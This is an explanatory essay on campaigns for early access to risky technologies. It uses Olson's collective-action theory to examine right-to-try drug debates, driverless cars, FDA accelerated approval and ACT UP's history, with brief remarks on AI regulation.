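# Early-access campaigns and precaution: AIDS drugs, right-to-try laws, self-driving cars and AI models

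## Who organises when a technology helps a few and exposes many

An early-access campaign is an organised attempt to persuade a regulator to allow a risky new technology sooner, or for more people, than planned. People with AIDS campaigned this way for unapproved drugs, and disabled travellers have done so for driverless cars. Companies and officials who decide when to release AI models now face similar demands. The regulator is also responsible for everyone else, including people who will never use the product. The people who benefit and the people who bear the risk are often different, and one group usually campaigns much more than the other.

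A blind woman in a suburb with a poor bus service depends on a relative or a paid driver to get to work or to the doctor. A self-driving car would let her leave the house alone whenever she liked. A man who crosses the road in front of that car did not order the ride, nobody asked whether he minded the car being there, and the chance that it will injure him on any given day is tiny. Her gain is a concentrated benefit, meaning a large benefit to a small, identifiable group. His exposure is a diffuse risk, meaning a small chance of harm spread over very many people. Each month that the car stays off the road, she goes without that independence, which is the cost of delay, while he notices nothing either way.

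### Why she has a lobby and he does not

The standard explanation comes from the economist Mancur Olson, whose book *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) challenged most social scientists' assumption that people with a common interest would act on it. Olson pointed out that when a group gets what it wants from politics, such as a tariff or a favourable rule, every member benefits, including those who did nothing to get it. In a large group, a self-interested member does not contribute, because her effort would hardly change the result and she would benefit from it anyway. She becomes a free rider, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines as someone who receives a benefit without contributing to the cost of producing it.

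If a rule is worth V in total to a group of n identical people, each receives V/n, and one of them will pay for the lobbying alone only if V/n exceeds its cost. Suppose the rule is worth $1 million and the lobbying costs $1,000. Each member of a group of ten would receive $100,000 and would gladly pay, while each member of a group of a million would receive only one dollar. Olson restated the point in a dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), writing that the incentive to act shrinks steadily as the group grows and vanishes in a large enough group. This can happen even when the large group has more at stake in total. The textbook chapter *Special Interest Politics*, from OpenStax, gives the example of a clean-air rule that costs ten companies $8 million each and gives 340 million Americans a benefit worth $10 each. The benefits come to about $3.4 billion against $80 million in costs,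 yet the companies are likely to lobby much harder.

Blind people number far more than ten, so small group size cannot fully explain why they organise. Olson described how large groups organise by offering selective incentives, which are rewards that only contributors receive or penalties that only non-contributors face. Trade unions have made membership a condition of the job, and American farm organisations have collected dues out of the rebates that farm cooperatives pay. Lobbying then becomes a by-product of an organisation that people joined for other reasons. An association that already gives blind members advice, services and company can lobby for driverless cars at little extra cost.

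The size of the possible benefit also matters. In a footnote about utopian movements, Olson conceded that when the hoped-for benefit is incalculably large, it could be worthwhile for a member of a large group to work for even a minuscule increase in the chance of getting it. A patient with a fatal illness and no remaining treatment is in much the same position.

The man crossing the road has none of these advantages. He belongs to what Olson called the "forgotten groups", such as taxpayers and consumers, who share vital interests but have no comparable lobby. He is worse placed than taxpayers, who know they belong to such a group. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching chapter on interest groups, uses the future victims of gun violence as its example of a badly organised group, because they do not yet know who they are. The same is true of the future victims of a driverless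 car, or of a drug with a rare side effect.

Olson's argument can be taken too far. People do give to charity and work for lost causes, and he admitted that the theory fits economic groups better than others. He also noted that voting and signing petitions take so little effort that people do them without weighing the return. The many are therefore weakest where taking part requires much more effort, such as in weekday hearings and technical consultations, where regulators do much of their business.

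### Wilson's four kinds of politics

Large groups also win sometimes, and the political scientist James Q. Wilson wanted to know when. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a book he edited, he sorted policies by whether their benefits and costs fall on a few people or on many. *Models of Regulation* (1982), DeLong's review of the book, lists Wilson's names for the four resulting categories. The examples below come from the Princeton chapter, the Stanford GSB course notes *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), and Gustavsson's *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (1980), which discusses Wilson's earlier work at length.

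| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits go to a few | Interest-group politics: unions and employers fight over what counts as an unfair labour practice | Client politics: one industry obtains a tax loophole and other taxpayers make up the difference |
| Benefits go to many | Entrepreneurial politics: Congress passes car-safety laws in the 1960s over the objections of organised business | Majoritarian politics: the government raises welfare payments |

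A request for early access partly fits client politics, since a few people would gain a lot and everyone else would bear a small burden. But according to Gustavsson, Wilson expected the winners to keep quiet so as not to provoke those who bear the burden into organising. Access advocates, who press for earlier or wider availability on behalf of those who would gain, generally want as much publicity as they can get.

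Part of the reason is a weakness that Gustavsson found in the table, which is that a policy's cell depends on the starting point. He gave the example of a proposal to cut the Swedish tax rate on one income bracket from 65 to 60 per cent. Compared with a world without income tax, people in that bracket are still paying for the many. Compared with the existing rate, they are receiving a favour at the majority's expense. The same applies to drugs and cars. If the starting point is a ban, the blind woman is asking for a concession. If the starting point is free access, the ban protects many people slightly by placing a burden on her, so she has a grievance. A campaigner who describes a drug as "withheld" is assuming the second starting point.

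DeLong reports another objection, from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, that often no one knows how the costs and benefits of a policy will fall. New technologies are an obvious case. With AI, analysts disagree even about which organised group to worry about. The law professor Gregory Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), applies Olson's argument and expects the largest technology firms to shape the rules that are supposed to bind them, because they care far more about the details than any voter does. The policy analyst Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argues that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. He is more concerned that lawyers, doctors, teachers and other professionals whose work AI threatens could press a central regulator to slow it down. If Ball is right, some of the people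 who stand to lose from AI also form concentrated groups, and the contest moves towards interest-group politics.

### The regulator's two errors

A regulator who must decide before the evidence is complete may wrongly approve something harmful or useless, or wrongly refuse something that works. A delay has the same effect as a refusal while it lasts. The statistical terms "type I error" and "type II error" are confusing here because writers on drug policy use them in opposite ways. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, an article on a website critical of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), calls the approval of a harmful product a type I error, while a column in The Daily Signal calls it a type II error.

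Both pieces argue that the FDA, which decides what medicines Americans can buy, has reason to fear wrongful approvals more than wrongful refusals or delays. The usual example is thalidomide, a sedative prescribed in Europe that caused severe birth defects when women took it in pregnancy. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey was still examining the US application when the harm came to light, and she became a national heroine for not having approved it yet. Hooper and Henderson, in *Two Thalidomide Disasters* (2024), count 12 American victims and recall that President Kennedy gave Kelsey an award in August 1962. They also correct the popular version of the story, in which the FDA had already rejected the drug.

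People harmed by an approved drug can be named and photographed, but people harmed by a wrongful refusal are hard to identify. Doctors can trace a child's missing limbs to a pill, but when a man dies of heart disease while the FDA studies a heart drug, neither his family nor his doctor can know whether the drug would have saved him. When the FDA ordered long animal studies of beta blockers, a class of heart drug, critics cited an estimate that the drugs would save at least ten thousand lives a year, according to Econlib, an economics reference site. Econlib also reports that Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, complained that his staff could no longer count the congressional hearings that attacked them for approving drugs. Henry Miller, a former official, recalled a supervisor who accepted that the data on a drug were compelling but still would not sign, saying, "think how bad it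 will look that we approved the drug so quickly."

Much of this testimony comes from people who want a weaker FDA, and an anecdote about one supervisor cannot show how often the agency errs. They still make a good case that the agency's incentives are lopsided, and Wilson, who was not campaigning, reached a similar view. DeLong reports that, in Wilson's account, federal officials concentrate on avoiding catastrophe, which at the FDA means thalidomide babies. It is still unclear how many patients are lost because of delays. DeLong writes of patients who "might (or might not)" have been saved, and many promising drugs turn out not to work, so anyone who counts the deaths from a delay is assuming that the drug works before trials have shown whether it does.

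Wrongful approvals are not always conspicuous either. Doctors noticed the injury thalidomide caused because it was so unusual. A drug that slightly raises the rate of heart attacks, in patients who often have them anyway, can do more damage without leaving an identifiable victim. The harm from a useless drug is even harder to detect. Regulators fear the harm that people can see, which is only part of the harm that wrongful approvals cause.

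### How advocates change who is visible

Campaigners can put faces to the victims of wrongful refusals, who otherwise appear only as an estimate of lives lost. Gustavsson notes, following Wilson, that a campaign against an "evil" tries to personify it in a corporation, an industry or a victim. Access advocates personify delay by bringing a patient to the hearing, giving her name and prognosis, and asking officials to explain to her why she must wait.

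The people a technology would help can organise before it is approved because they already know who they are. Dying patients and blind travellers can campaign for a product, while the casualties of a bad approval can only be estimated as a percentage. After an approval, it is possible to identify the people the product has injured, but not those a refusal would have failed. *Part 18*, a textbook from Whatcom Community College, suggests that democratic politics probably favours whoever can be identified. If so, regulators feel pressure to approve from identifiable people beforehand and expect blame from different identifiable people afterwards. AIDS activists used the first kind of pressure with great skill, but how far regulators yield to organised groups in general is an empirical question.

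### Risk to oneself and risk to others

A dying patient who takes an untested drug mainly endangers herself, and she can ask what doctors know, weigh it against the certainty of her illness, and decide. A blind passenger in a self-driving car also accepts a risk, but her ride endangers pedestrians too, who neither use the technology nor agreed to the risk. This is called third-party risk. Ball, writing about AI, similarly refers to "uninvolved third parties", who are neither the user nor the developer.

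The line between consenting users and exposed bystanders is not sharp. Thalidomide, the most famous drug disaster, did its worst harm to children whose mothers had taken the drug. A patient's consent also means little if the only account of the risks comes from the drug's maker. Pedestrians haven't consented to self-driving cars, but they may benefit from them, since human drivers kill pedestrians too and a machine that drives better would lower that risk. Some street-safety advocates think this comparison is too generous to the machines, and a July 2026 headline in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Archives* calls the human-driver standard that the robotaxi company Waymo surpasses "way-too-low".

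People who want to protect the pedestrian usually appeal to the precautionary principle, a name people use for two quite different rules. Under the weak rule, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to act against a serious threat. Governments endorsed a version of this at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, limited to cost-effective measures against environmental damage. The weak rule permits caution without requiring any particular amount, so a regulator could satisfy it by letting driverless cars onto a few streets at low speed and watching what happens. Under the strong rule, no one may introduce a technology that might cause serious harm until its promoter has shown that it is safe. This moves the burden of proof to the promoter, and the blind woman has to wait for a driverless car until the company produces evidence that it can hardly collect without putting its cars on the road.

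The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose criticism of the precautionary principle Dickinson draws on, objects that the strong form contradicts itself. Refusing a drug or a car can also cause serious harm, so a regulator who applied the rule consistently would have to forbid the refusal too. In practice, people avoid the contradiction by looking at the new risk and ignoring the familiar one. The objection does not apply to the weak form. A defender of the strong form has one reasonable reply, that imposing a new danger on someone who never agreed to it is worse than failing to remove an old one. That reply is strong when the person at risk is a pedestrian, but very weak when she is a dying patient who asks to take the risk herself.

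### Who is speaking

Demands for early access tend to be made in the name of the people who would benefit, but three parties with different interests may be behind them. These are the patients or passengers themselves, the organisations that speak for them, and the firms that make money if the regulator approves. The organisations also have their own members, staff and donors to consider.

The beneficiaries, their advocates and the seller can all appear on one page. Waymo's *From the road* (14 October 2026) announces that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa can now hail one of its cars. It quotes Bob Kelly, the founder of the San Diego Seniors Community Foundation, who calls transport "the lifeline of independence for older adults". Older riders are the beneficiaries, Kelly's foundation speaks for them, and Waymo chose the quotation and published it. This is not improper, and Kelly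 may be right. Waymo has also made its case under its own name in Washington, D.C. Its June 2026 article in a local newspaper, *Navigating the Future*, promised safer and more equitable transport while the company's cars awaited the city council's approval.

On Olson's reasoning, the seller is the party most certain to organise, since a single firm with a large stake has no free riders. Its interests match the patient's as long as the product works. Both lose if a regulator wrongly refuses a good drug, but if the regulator approves a useless one, the patient loses time and money while the maker earns revenue until someone finds out. A patient organisation may notice this problem early because its members take the drug, or it may not look very hard if the maker pays part of its budget.

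## Three views of a demand for early access

Most people who argue about when to give patients an unproven drug take one of three positions. Some would let patients who could benefit have it immediately. Others would make everyone wait until trials show that it works. A third group would allow early use under conditions that a regulator can enforce.

### Access first

*Terminal Patients Need Better Access to Drugs and Clinical Trial Information* (Seliger and Stillman, 2025) makes the patient's case for early access. Jake Seliger was 40 and dying of tongue cancer when he wrote most of the memo with his wife, Bess Stillman. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, published it after his death. Surgeons removed his first tumour in October 2022. The cancer came back the following April, surgeons removed his whole tongue in May, and by July the cancer had returned. A witness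 who described his case to the New Hampshire legislature put the median life expectancy for his condition at six months.

The FDA withholds unproven drugs to protect patients from harm. Seliger replied that it was protecting him "so that I can die from cancer instead". The risk of taking a drug depends on what the patient would face without it. A healthy person who takes a dangerous drug may lose decades of life, whereas Seliger expected to lose months, and a drug that worked might give him years. He accepted that makers should test a drug for basic safety first. After that, he would let them sell it to terminal patients without complete results from phase 2 trials, which look for signs that a drug works, or phase 3 trials, which compare it with existing treatment in large groups.

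Seliger's main example was MCLA-158, an experimental antibody that he thought might have saved his tongue if he could have had it in April 2023. He later received it in a trial, and it halted his fast-growing tumours. He wrote that it "arrests cancer in about 70% of patients", while 20 to 30 per cent respond to standard treatment. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since a tumour can stop growing without shrinking. The maker was nonetheless planning a phase 3 trial, which Seliger called "crazy".

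The drug Seliger backed, now called petosemtamab, has done well in a phase 3 trial. Adding it to a standard immunotherapy halved the risk of death, according to *Petosemtamab Plus Pembrolizumab Hits Phase 3 OS, ORR Primary End Points* (Kret, 2026). The trial enrolled people whose disease was already beyond surgery and who had taken no drugs for it at that stage, so it cannot show whether early treatment would have spared his tongue. Supporters of access can point to everyone who died of the disease while researchers were testing the drug, and supporters of trials can answer that nobody could have known the size of the benefit without comparing two groups of patients.

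Seliger and Stillman also knew things about the system that its managers had apparently missed. A patient who wants an experimental drug usually has to join a trial, and the main way to find one is through a government website, ClinicalTrials.gov. Stillman gave a summary of her husband's case to a group of physicians. Ten sent back their top five search results, and no two had found the same trial. A consultant then narrowed thousands of results to five, but two of those had unpublished rules that excluded Stillman's husband. About 6 per cent of American cancer patients take part in treatment trials, and the couple attribute part of the low rate to obstacles like these. A regulator is also badly placed to judge how much keeping his tongue matters to a particular man.

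Jeffrey Singer, a doctor and senior fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reaches a similar conclusion from the value of freedom. Singer (2026), in *The Right to Try Isn't the Same as the Ability to Try*, argues that the FDA judges whether a drug is safe and effective enough for a whole population, while a dying patient has to judge whether to take the risk herself. He holds that competent adults should be free to decide this "even when efficacy is uncertain", so in his view the choice is rightly the patient's even if the drug turns out badly.

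In his Cato Institute post *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can't They Use It?* (2026), Singer adds that the present system already rations treatment, because regulators decide for everyone how much uncertainty is acceptable. He would take away the FDA's power to block a drug, let independent organisations publish competing assessments of it, and leave the final decision to "the individuals who bear the risk". He also proposes smaller changes to expanded access, the FDA programme that lets patients outside a trial receive an unapproved drug. Doctors would file a short certificate instead of a long application, one ethics board would review each request instead of several, and the FDA would answer within 24 to 48 hours.

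Seliger and Singer disagree about whether drug companies should have to supply their drugs to terminal patients. Seliger wanted to shorten the wait by whatever means worked, so he would have made companies do this as a condition of continuing towards approval, which he called "federally forced compassion". Singer thinks a company should be free to refuse to supply a drug, just as a patient is free to refuse to take one.

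Parents argue for early access on behalf of their children. Riley (2026), in *We saved our daughter overseas*, writes that no family should have to travel to another continent for a chance to save a child's life. Singer's principle fits her situation less well than it fits Seliger's, because a parent accepts the risk for the child who bears it.

### Evidence first

Gregg Gonsalves has also lived with a fatal diagnosis. He campaigned for faster drug approval with ACT UP, the AIDS activist group, and learned that he had HIV shortly before effective treatments arrived in the mid-1990s. In *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, an essay for The Nation, Gonsalves (2023) argues that patient groups now invoke only half of what the activists stood for. The activists wanted drugs sooner, but they also found that many of the drugs on their way to the FDA did not work, or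 did not work well enough, and approving those faster would have saved nobody. Their slogan became "Access AND answers".

Gonsalves's central argument is that letting companies sell a drug before its trials are finished weakens their incentive to finish them. Trials are expensive, and companies pay for them because they cannot sell a drug until the trials succeed. He calls marketing approval "the only carrot" the FDA has for getting companies to finish their studies. Once a company is selling the drug, a good result adds little to its income and a bad one could end sales, so the company has reason to run the trial slowly. He is criticizing the Promising Pathways Act, a bill that would let companies sell drugs on a conditional approval and give them up to eight years to supply proof. That proof could come from registries, which are running records of patients who took the drug, instead of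 from rigorous trials.

A registry can mislead even honest doctors. Suppose a drug does nothing, and the only patients who get it are those fit enough to travel to a specialist hospital. They would have lived nine months anyway, while the average patient with the disease lives six. Even if doctors record everything accurately, the drug will appear to add three months of life. Randomised trials avoid this because chance decides who gets the drug, so the two groups start out alike. As a historical example, Gonsalves notes that until the early 1960s American companies had to show only that a drug was safe, and that officials who later reviewed the drugs sold under that rule judged a third of them ineffective.

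Céline Gounder, a physician, applies the same argument to the present campaign for right-to-try laws, which let some patients seek unapproved drugs without the FDA's permission. In *Medical freedom is a market, and it is selling you control*, Gounder (2026) says that the AIDS activists also wanted "the right to know", and that current campaigners have dropped that demand. Her example is convalescent plasma, which is blood plasma from people who have recovered from an infection. During the Covid pandemic more than 100,000 Americans received it through expanded access, and the FDA authorised it based on what doctors observed in them. She writes that the United States largely failed to run the randomised trials that could have tested it. *Generating Evidence from Expanded Access Use of Rare Disease Medicines* reports that later randomised trials did not confirm any benefit to hospital patients.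 A trial using a fraction of the recipients could have given doctors an answer much earlier.

Gounder also sees desperate people as a market. She thinks the campaign for experimental drugs sells customers a feeling of control, as do sellers of supplements and of a $2,499 full-body scan. The bill she has in mind is a successor to the 2018 federal right-to-try law. *Biggs Introduces Right to Try Bill* (Rossmann, 2026) describes it as a route to treatments made for an individual patient, open to people with life-threatening or severely debilitating diseases who have no approved option left. As Gounder reads it, families would pay, manufacturers would have no duty to supply, and nobody could sue if the treatment went wrong. A buyer in such a market cannot learn from her own case whether she got what she paid for, because everyone will blame the disease if she dies and she will credit the drug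 if she lives.

Her essay acknowledges that paid specialists and professional societies assured doctors that the new opioid painkillers rarely caused addiction, a mistake that helped to kill hundreds of thousands of people. She also concedes that gene-based treatments designed for one patient do not suit large trials with a placebo group. This is a serious difficulty for the evidence-first view, because a drug made for one person has no comparison group.

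The remaining argument concerns people who never gave their consent. If a trial is never finished, most of those harmed are future patients. A woman who will develop melanoma in 2035 cannot attend a hearing in 2026, and like pedestrians who have no say over driverless cars, she does not belong to an organised group. Taxpayers and insurance customers also help pay for drugs that don't work. But the argument from consent can support Seliger too. If the FDA makes him wait so that later patients will know more, it is using him for their benefit without his consent.

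### Access on conditions

Gonsalves and Gounder think a regulator can avoid this conflict, and both recommend the "parallel track" that AIDS activists proposed. Companies gave new drugs free to patients outside the trials while the trials continued. Gonsalves recalls that they offered several early HIV drugs to tens of thousands of people this way. Because a company could not yet charge for the drug, it still needed a successful trial. Gounder stresses that the activists wanted data on every patient who took a drug this way.

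The general argument for conditions is that they let a regulator revise its decision as results come in. It may be right to give a drug to dying patients this year but wait until next year, when more is known, to give it to everyone else. If the people with most at stake go first, fewer people are exposed while the risk is least understood, and those few have the strongest reason to accept it. Writers on technology use "staged access" to mean a release that starts with a limited group and widens as the evidence and safeguards improve. The regulator must also be able to withdraw permission when the results are bad.

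Walker, Rogers and Entwistle (2014), in *Ethical Justifications for Access to Unapproved Medical Interventions*, offer a moral basis for such conditions. They treat special access as an act of compassion towards people with few options, and argue that patients who accept it take on limited obligations. One obvious obligation is to let doctors record what happened. Seliger would have agreed, since he proposed a provisional market in which any physician who prescribed an unproven drug to a terminal patient had to report how the patient took it and what effect it had. To reassure the companies, however, he would have kept those reports out of a drug's first application for full approval, so the FDA could not have used them in the decision where they mattered most.

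The FDA already makes this kind of bargain on a large scale. Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug on early evidence, on condition that it later confirms the benefit. The early evidence is usually a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for survival because it shows up sooner. The company is paid from the start, so Gonsalves's point about the carrot applies in full.

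Singer's own example, RP1, went through this process. It is an engineered herpes virus that doctors inject into melanoma tumours, and the FDA rejected it twice, the second time in April 2026. *Replimune's rollercoaster* (Carey) reports that FDA briefing documents in July suggested the maker's statistical method had inflated the number of responses in a trial with no comparison group. An outside panel disagreed with the agency's scientists, and doctors and patients pressed for another look. *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the FDA approved the drug on 6 August, subject to a phase 3 trial with results expected in late 2027. The FDA (2026) said that one patient in four had responded, for a median of nearly 14 months, and that it had considered the views of patient advocates. Until the phase 3 results are available, nobody can say whether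 the rejections delayed a useful drug or the FDA approved one that doesn't work.

Three months later the FDA did the same for Seliger's disease. *FDA Approves Amivantamab and Hyaluronidase for Metastatic HNSCC* (Kandel, 2026) describes an accelerated approval for patients whose head and neck cancer has grown despite chemotherapy and immunotherapy. The FDA based the approval on 102 patients, 42 per cent of whom responded. This is close to the standard that Seliger, who died before the approval, had asked for.

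Cancer drugs provide the best evidence of what early access achieves. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, studied 90 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA allowed early between 2012 and 2020. About 179,000 people on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, received the drugs during the early period. For each use, the researchers checked whether trials had found longer survival, then modelled how much longer patients had lived than they would have on the older treatment. They estimated a total gain of 76,164 years of life. Medicare spent an additional $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each of those years. Seliger and Stillman's claim that ordering the FDA to approve drugs earlier would cost nothing can therefore be true only of the agency's own budget.

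The gain was spread very unevenly. Three of the 90 approvals, for one melanoma drug and two lung cancer drugs, produced 68 per cent of it. Fewer than half of the patients received a drug for a use in which it lengthened life, and 17 per cent received one for a use that was later withdrawn. The FDA could not have known in advance which three approvals would produce most of the gain. A stricter rule would have deprived many patients of years of life, but under the rule in force many others received expensive treatment that did not extend their lives.

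A condition also has to be enforced, and the record is mixed. Naci and colleagues cite a finding that nearly half of the accelerated approvals granted between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. Du, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, examined the 161 American cancer approvals up to August 2025 that were based on trials without a comparison group. The FDA had converted 71 to regular approval, 23 had been withdrawn, and 67 were still awaiting confirmation. Some of the 67 are recent, so the number alone does not show that companies are delaying.

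Withdrawing a drug is harder than it sounds, and Olson's account of small groups helps explain why. By the time a confirmatory trial fails, some patients are taking the drug and believe it keeps them alive. They know that withdrawal would affect them, they have a lot to lose, and the company that sells the drug is on their side.

### Four questions that divide them

All three sides accept that delay can kill and that useless drugs do harm. They disagree about whether the regulator is the real obstacle, whether early access destroys evidence, who bears the risk, and who the advocates represent.

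Seliger wrote that the FDA "stands in the way", while Gounder thinks the usual obstacle is a company that will not supply the drug. FactCheck.org's *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026) gives figures that support her. Between 2019 and 2023 the FDA granted 17,806 of 17,964 expanded-access requests for single patients, or 99 per cent, and Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told the site that companies refuse far more often than the agency does. But a doctor needs the company's agreement as well as the FDA's, so a patient whom the company turns away may never appear in the FDA's count. The Goldwater Institute's *Dead On Arrival Report* (2016) blames the FDA even for the companies' refusals. Small firms can earn nothing until the agency approves a drug, so early access offers them what the institute calls "all risks and no rewards".

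Company records would help settle this if they showed how many requests each firm refused and whether the reason was cost, short supply, fear of lawsuits or fear of the FDA. The 2018 federal right-to-try law also provides evidence, because it removed the need for the FDA's permission. If that had been the main barrier, use should have risen sharply, but Singer, who supported the law, concedes that it did not.

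On the second question, Gonsalves fears that companies which can already sell a drug will not finish testing it. *Generating Evidence from Expanded Access Use of Rare Disease Medicines* warns that expanded access can also undermine enrolment in trials. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Right–to-Try Does Not Undermine Clinical Trials* (2026) disputes this. It argues that most abandoned trials stop because they run out of patients or money, and that state access programmes could collect results in humans that small firms cannot otherwise afford. The shortage of patients can also support the other side, because losing volunteers does the most harm to a trial that already has too few. The danger probably varies with the disease. For a common cancer, with some 94 per cent of patients outside trials, there are enough patients for both trials and access programmes, but a rare disease may have only a few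 dozen eligible people in the country. Researchers could test this by comparing the change in enrolment after an access programme opens with the change in similar trials without one. They could also compare how long companies take to finish trials of drugs that are already on sale and drugs that are not.

Who bears the risk is partly a matter of fact. Under Singer's rule, the people at risk choose. He can say that for a cancer drug this mostly means the patient, but for a driverless car it would also include the pedestrian. Counts of injuries to people who never used the product would show how far the risk spreads, and records of who paid would show how much of the cost falls on others. Researchers could also question patients after they sign a consent form to see whether they understood the odds. If early access leaves less known about a treatment, data can't settle whether future patients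 have been wronged or have only missed a benefit that nobody owed them.

The Goldwater Institute promotes its bill with a poll in which 90 per cent of respondents thought it important that patients with terminal or rare diseases reach promising treatments before full approval. Gounder objects that the institute wrote of "Americans" in its email when the pollster had questioned 1,000 registered voters, and that hardly anyone would call such access unimportant. Patient groups also disagree with one another. Gonsalves accuses some of repeating drug companies' talking points, and he praises the National Organization for Rare Disorders for opposing the Promising Pathways Act, which it said would expose patients to unsafe and ineffective medicines. AIDS activists split openly in 1994 over how fast the FDA should approve a new drug.

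A better poll would ask people who have the disease to choose between, for example, a drug now with a one-in-four chance of shrinking the tumour and a drug in three years that trials have shown to prolong life. Someone with six months left may well answer differently from someone newly diagnosed, and an organisation that speaks for both would have to say which it represents. It would also help to know who funds each group, and whether groups that take money from drug companies make different demands from those that don't.

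## AIDS activists and the speed of drug approval

In their slogan, AIDS activists asked for both access and answers. Their campaign is a good test of whether patients can have both, because the same network pressed the FDA to move faster in 1988 and asked it to hold a drug back in 1994. In between, companies released several HIV drugs on different terms, and doctors learned much more about some than about others. The record suggests that early access need not prevent researchers from learning whether a drug works, but it often does when a company starts selling the drug before a large enough trial is under way.

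### The protest at the FDA

In 1987 the FDA approved AZT, the first drug against HIV. AZT blocks an enzyme that the virus needs to copy itself, and its side effects were severe. Taken alone, it extended life after an AIDS diagnosis by less than four months, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Patients were angry that the FDA took about ten years to approve a drug when people lived about three years after diagnosis, according to *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters*, a history from the Washington public broadcaster WETA. AIDS had already killed 45,000 Americans. Some patients brought medicines home from abroad in their luggage and shared them through unofficial clinics.

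The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) formed in New York in 1987, partly because of AZT's price. David Barr, an early member, recalled that the first demonstrations simply let people express their anger (Michigan Public, 2019). Members then realised that protest could be a tactic. They worked out which government rules and trial practices stood in their way, and used demonstrations to make officials listen to their proposed solutions.

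On 11 October 1988 more than 1,000 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. Some lay on the steps under cardboard tombstones, one of which read "I got the placebo". Peter Staley, a 27-year-old former bond trader with AIDS, climbed the front of the building and taped up a banner. Police arrested nearly 175 people, most of them for loitering. The organisers had sent journalists a press kit and had given demonstrators a handbook of more than forty pages on the drug approval process, so that ordinary protesters could explain the group's demands to reporters.

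ACT UP wanted the FDA to shorten the approval process once a company had shown that a drug was safe and could work in theory. It wanted trials to admit a wider range of patients, and insurers to pay for experimental treatment. It also wanted researchers to stop running placebo trials, in which some patients randomly receive a dummy pill, and to test new drugs against existing or other experimental ones instead. The group denied that it wanted drugs without proof of safety or efficacy, saying, "We are simply asking the FDA to do it quicker."

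Within a week the FDA announced a rule intended to speed up approval of drugs for AIDS and other life-threatening illnesses. Officials can hardly have drafted it from scratch in that time, so the protest probably hurried along work they had already begun. Martin Delaney of Project Inform, a San Francisco treatment group, said, "We got a nickel when we needed a dollar." Staley later said the agency gave in to almost all of ACT UP's demands within nine months.

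The activists also found unexpected allies. The conservative commentator Pat Buchanan told Staley on television that a person with AIDS should be able to take whatever drug gave him hope, and the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute argued for deregulation. ACT UP accepted their support but did not adopt their position. *Ten Texts on Saquinavir* (Harrington, 2001), a collection of documents by an activist who took part in most of these events, reprints testimony that ACT UP's Jim Eigo gave to a federal committee in May 1989. Eigo said his group disagreed with "the radical deregulators of the right", who would flood the market with safe but useless AIDS drugs.

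### The parallel track

At an international AIDS conference in Montreal in June 1989, ACT UP presented its own plan for testing drugs. The plan, *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989), argues that the existing trials failed both patients and science. Only about 7,000 Americans had joined a trial, fewer than 0.5 per cent of those with the virus. Half of all people with AIDS could not tolerate AZT, which excluded them from most trials of HIV drugs because those trials either tested AZT or compared another drug with it.

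The agenda calls placebo trials "a medically-sanctioned form of Russian roulette", and it also objects to them on practical grounds. Patients who suspected they were on a placebo dropped out or secretly took other drugs. This blurred the results, so researchers had to recruit more people and wait longer. ACT UP also wanted trials to stop using death or a worsening infection as the measure of failure wherever any treatment existed outside the trial. To do that, researchers had to find an earlier sign that a drug was working.

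On 17 August 1989 fifteen AIDS organisations presented an FDA advisory committee with a joint plan for the parallel track. A drug would qualify once early trials had found a tolerably safe dose and some preliminary evidence that it worked. People who could not join a controlled trial could then get it from their own doctors, who would report every patient's side effects and, where possible, whether the drug had helped. The organisations predicted that the programme would not take volunteers away from trials, because most people with HIV could not join one. The committee endorsed the plan.

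The first big test was ddI, a chemical relative of AZT. From 1989 the parallel track gave ddI to 16,000 people while researchers compared it with AZT in a trial. In 1991 the FDA approved it on early results from that trial. After eight weeks, patients who switched from AZT to ddI had gained about fifteen CD4 cells (the white blood cells that HIV destroys) per cubic millimetre of blood, while those who stayed on AZT went on losing them. A year later the completed trial confirmed that patients did better on ddI, though only modestly. The drug also occasionally caused fatal inflammation of the pancreas.

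Doctors still got their answer from the trial, even though 16,000 people had the drug. In *Access versus Answers*, Harrington (1996) nonetheless thinks that the activists chose a slow way to get it. He argues that a much larger trial would have produced results within six months instead of three years, and nobody would have needed a parallel track. He says little about the drawback, which is that many of the extra patients would have been randomly assigned to the older drug.

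### Approval on a promise

In 1992 David Kessler, the FDA's commissioner, turned the method that had worked for ddI into the accelerated approval rule. Under the rule, a company can start selling a drug once the FDA judges that a change in a surrogate endpoint, such as the CD4 count, is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, meaning that patients live longer or feel better. The company must then run a confirmatory trial that measures the benefit itself. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds and can withdraw it if the trial fails.

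A surrogate such as CD4 count can mislead because the rise in CD4 cells may be too small or too brief to matter, or because a drug's side effects may cancel out its benefits. The biostatistician Thomas Fleming reviewed 16 randomised trials of AZT and related drugs, and found that rising CD4 counts went with longer survival in only two. The change in CD4 count predicted the outcome about half the time, no better than chance.

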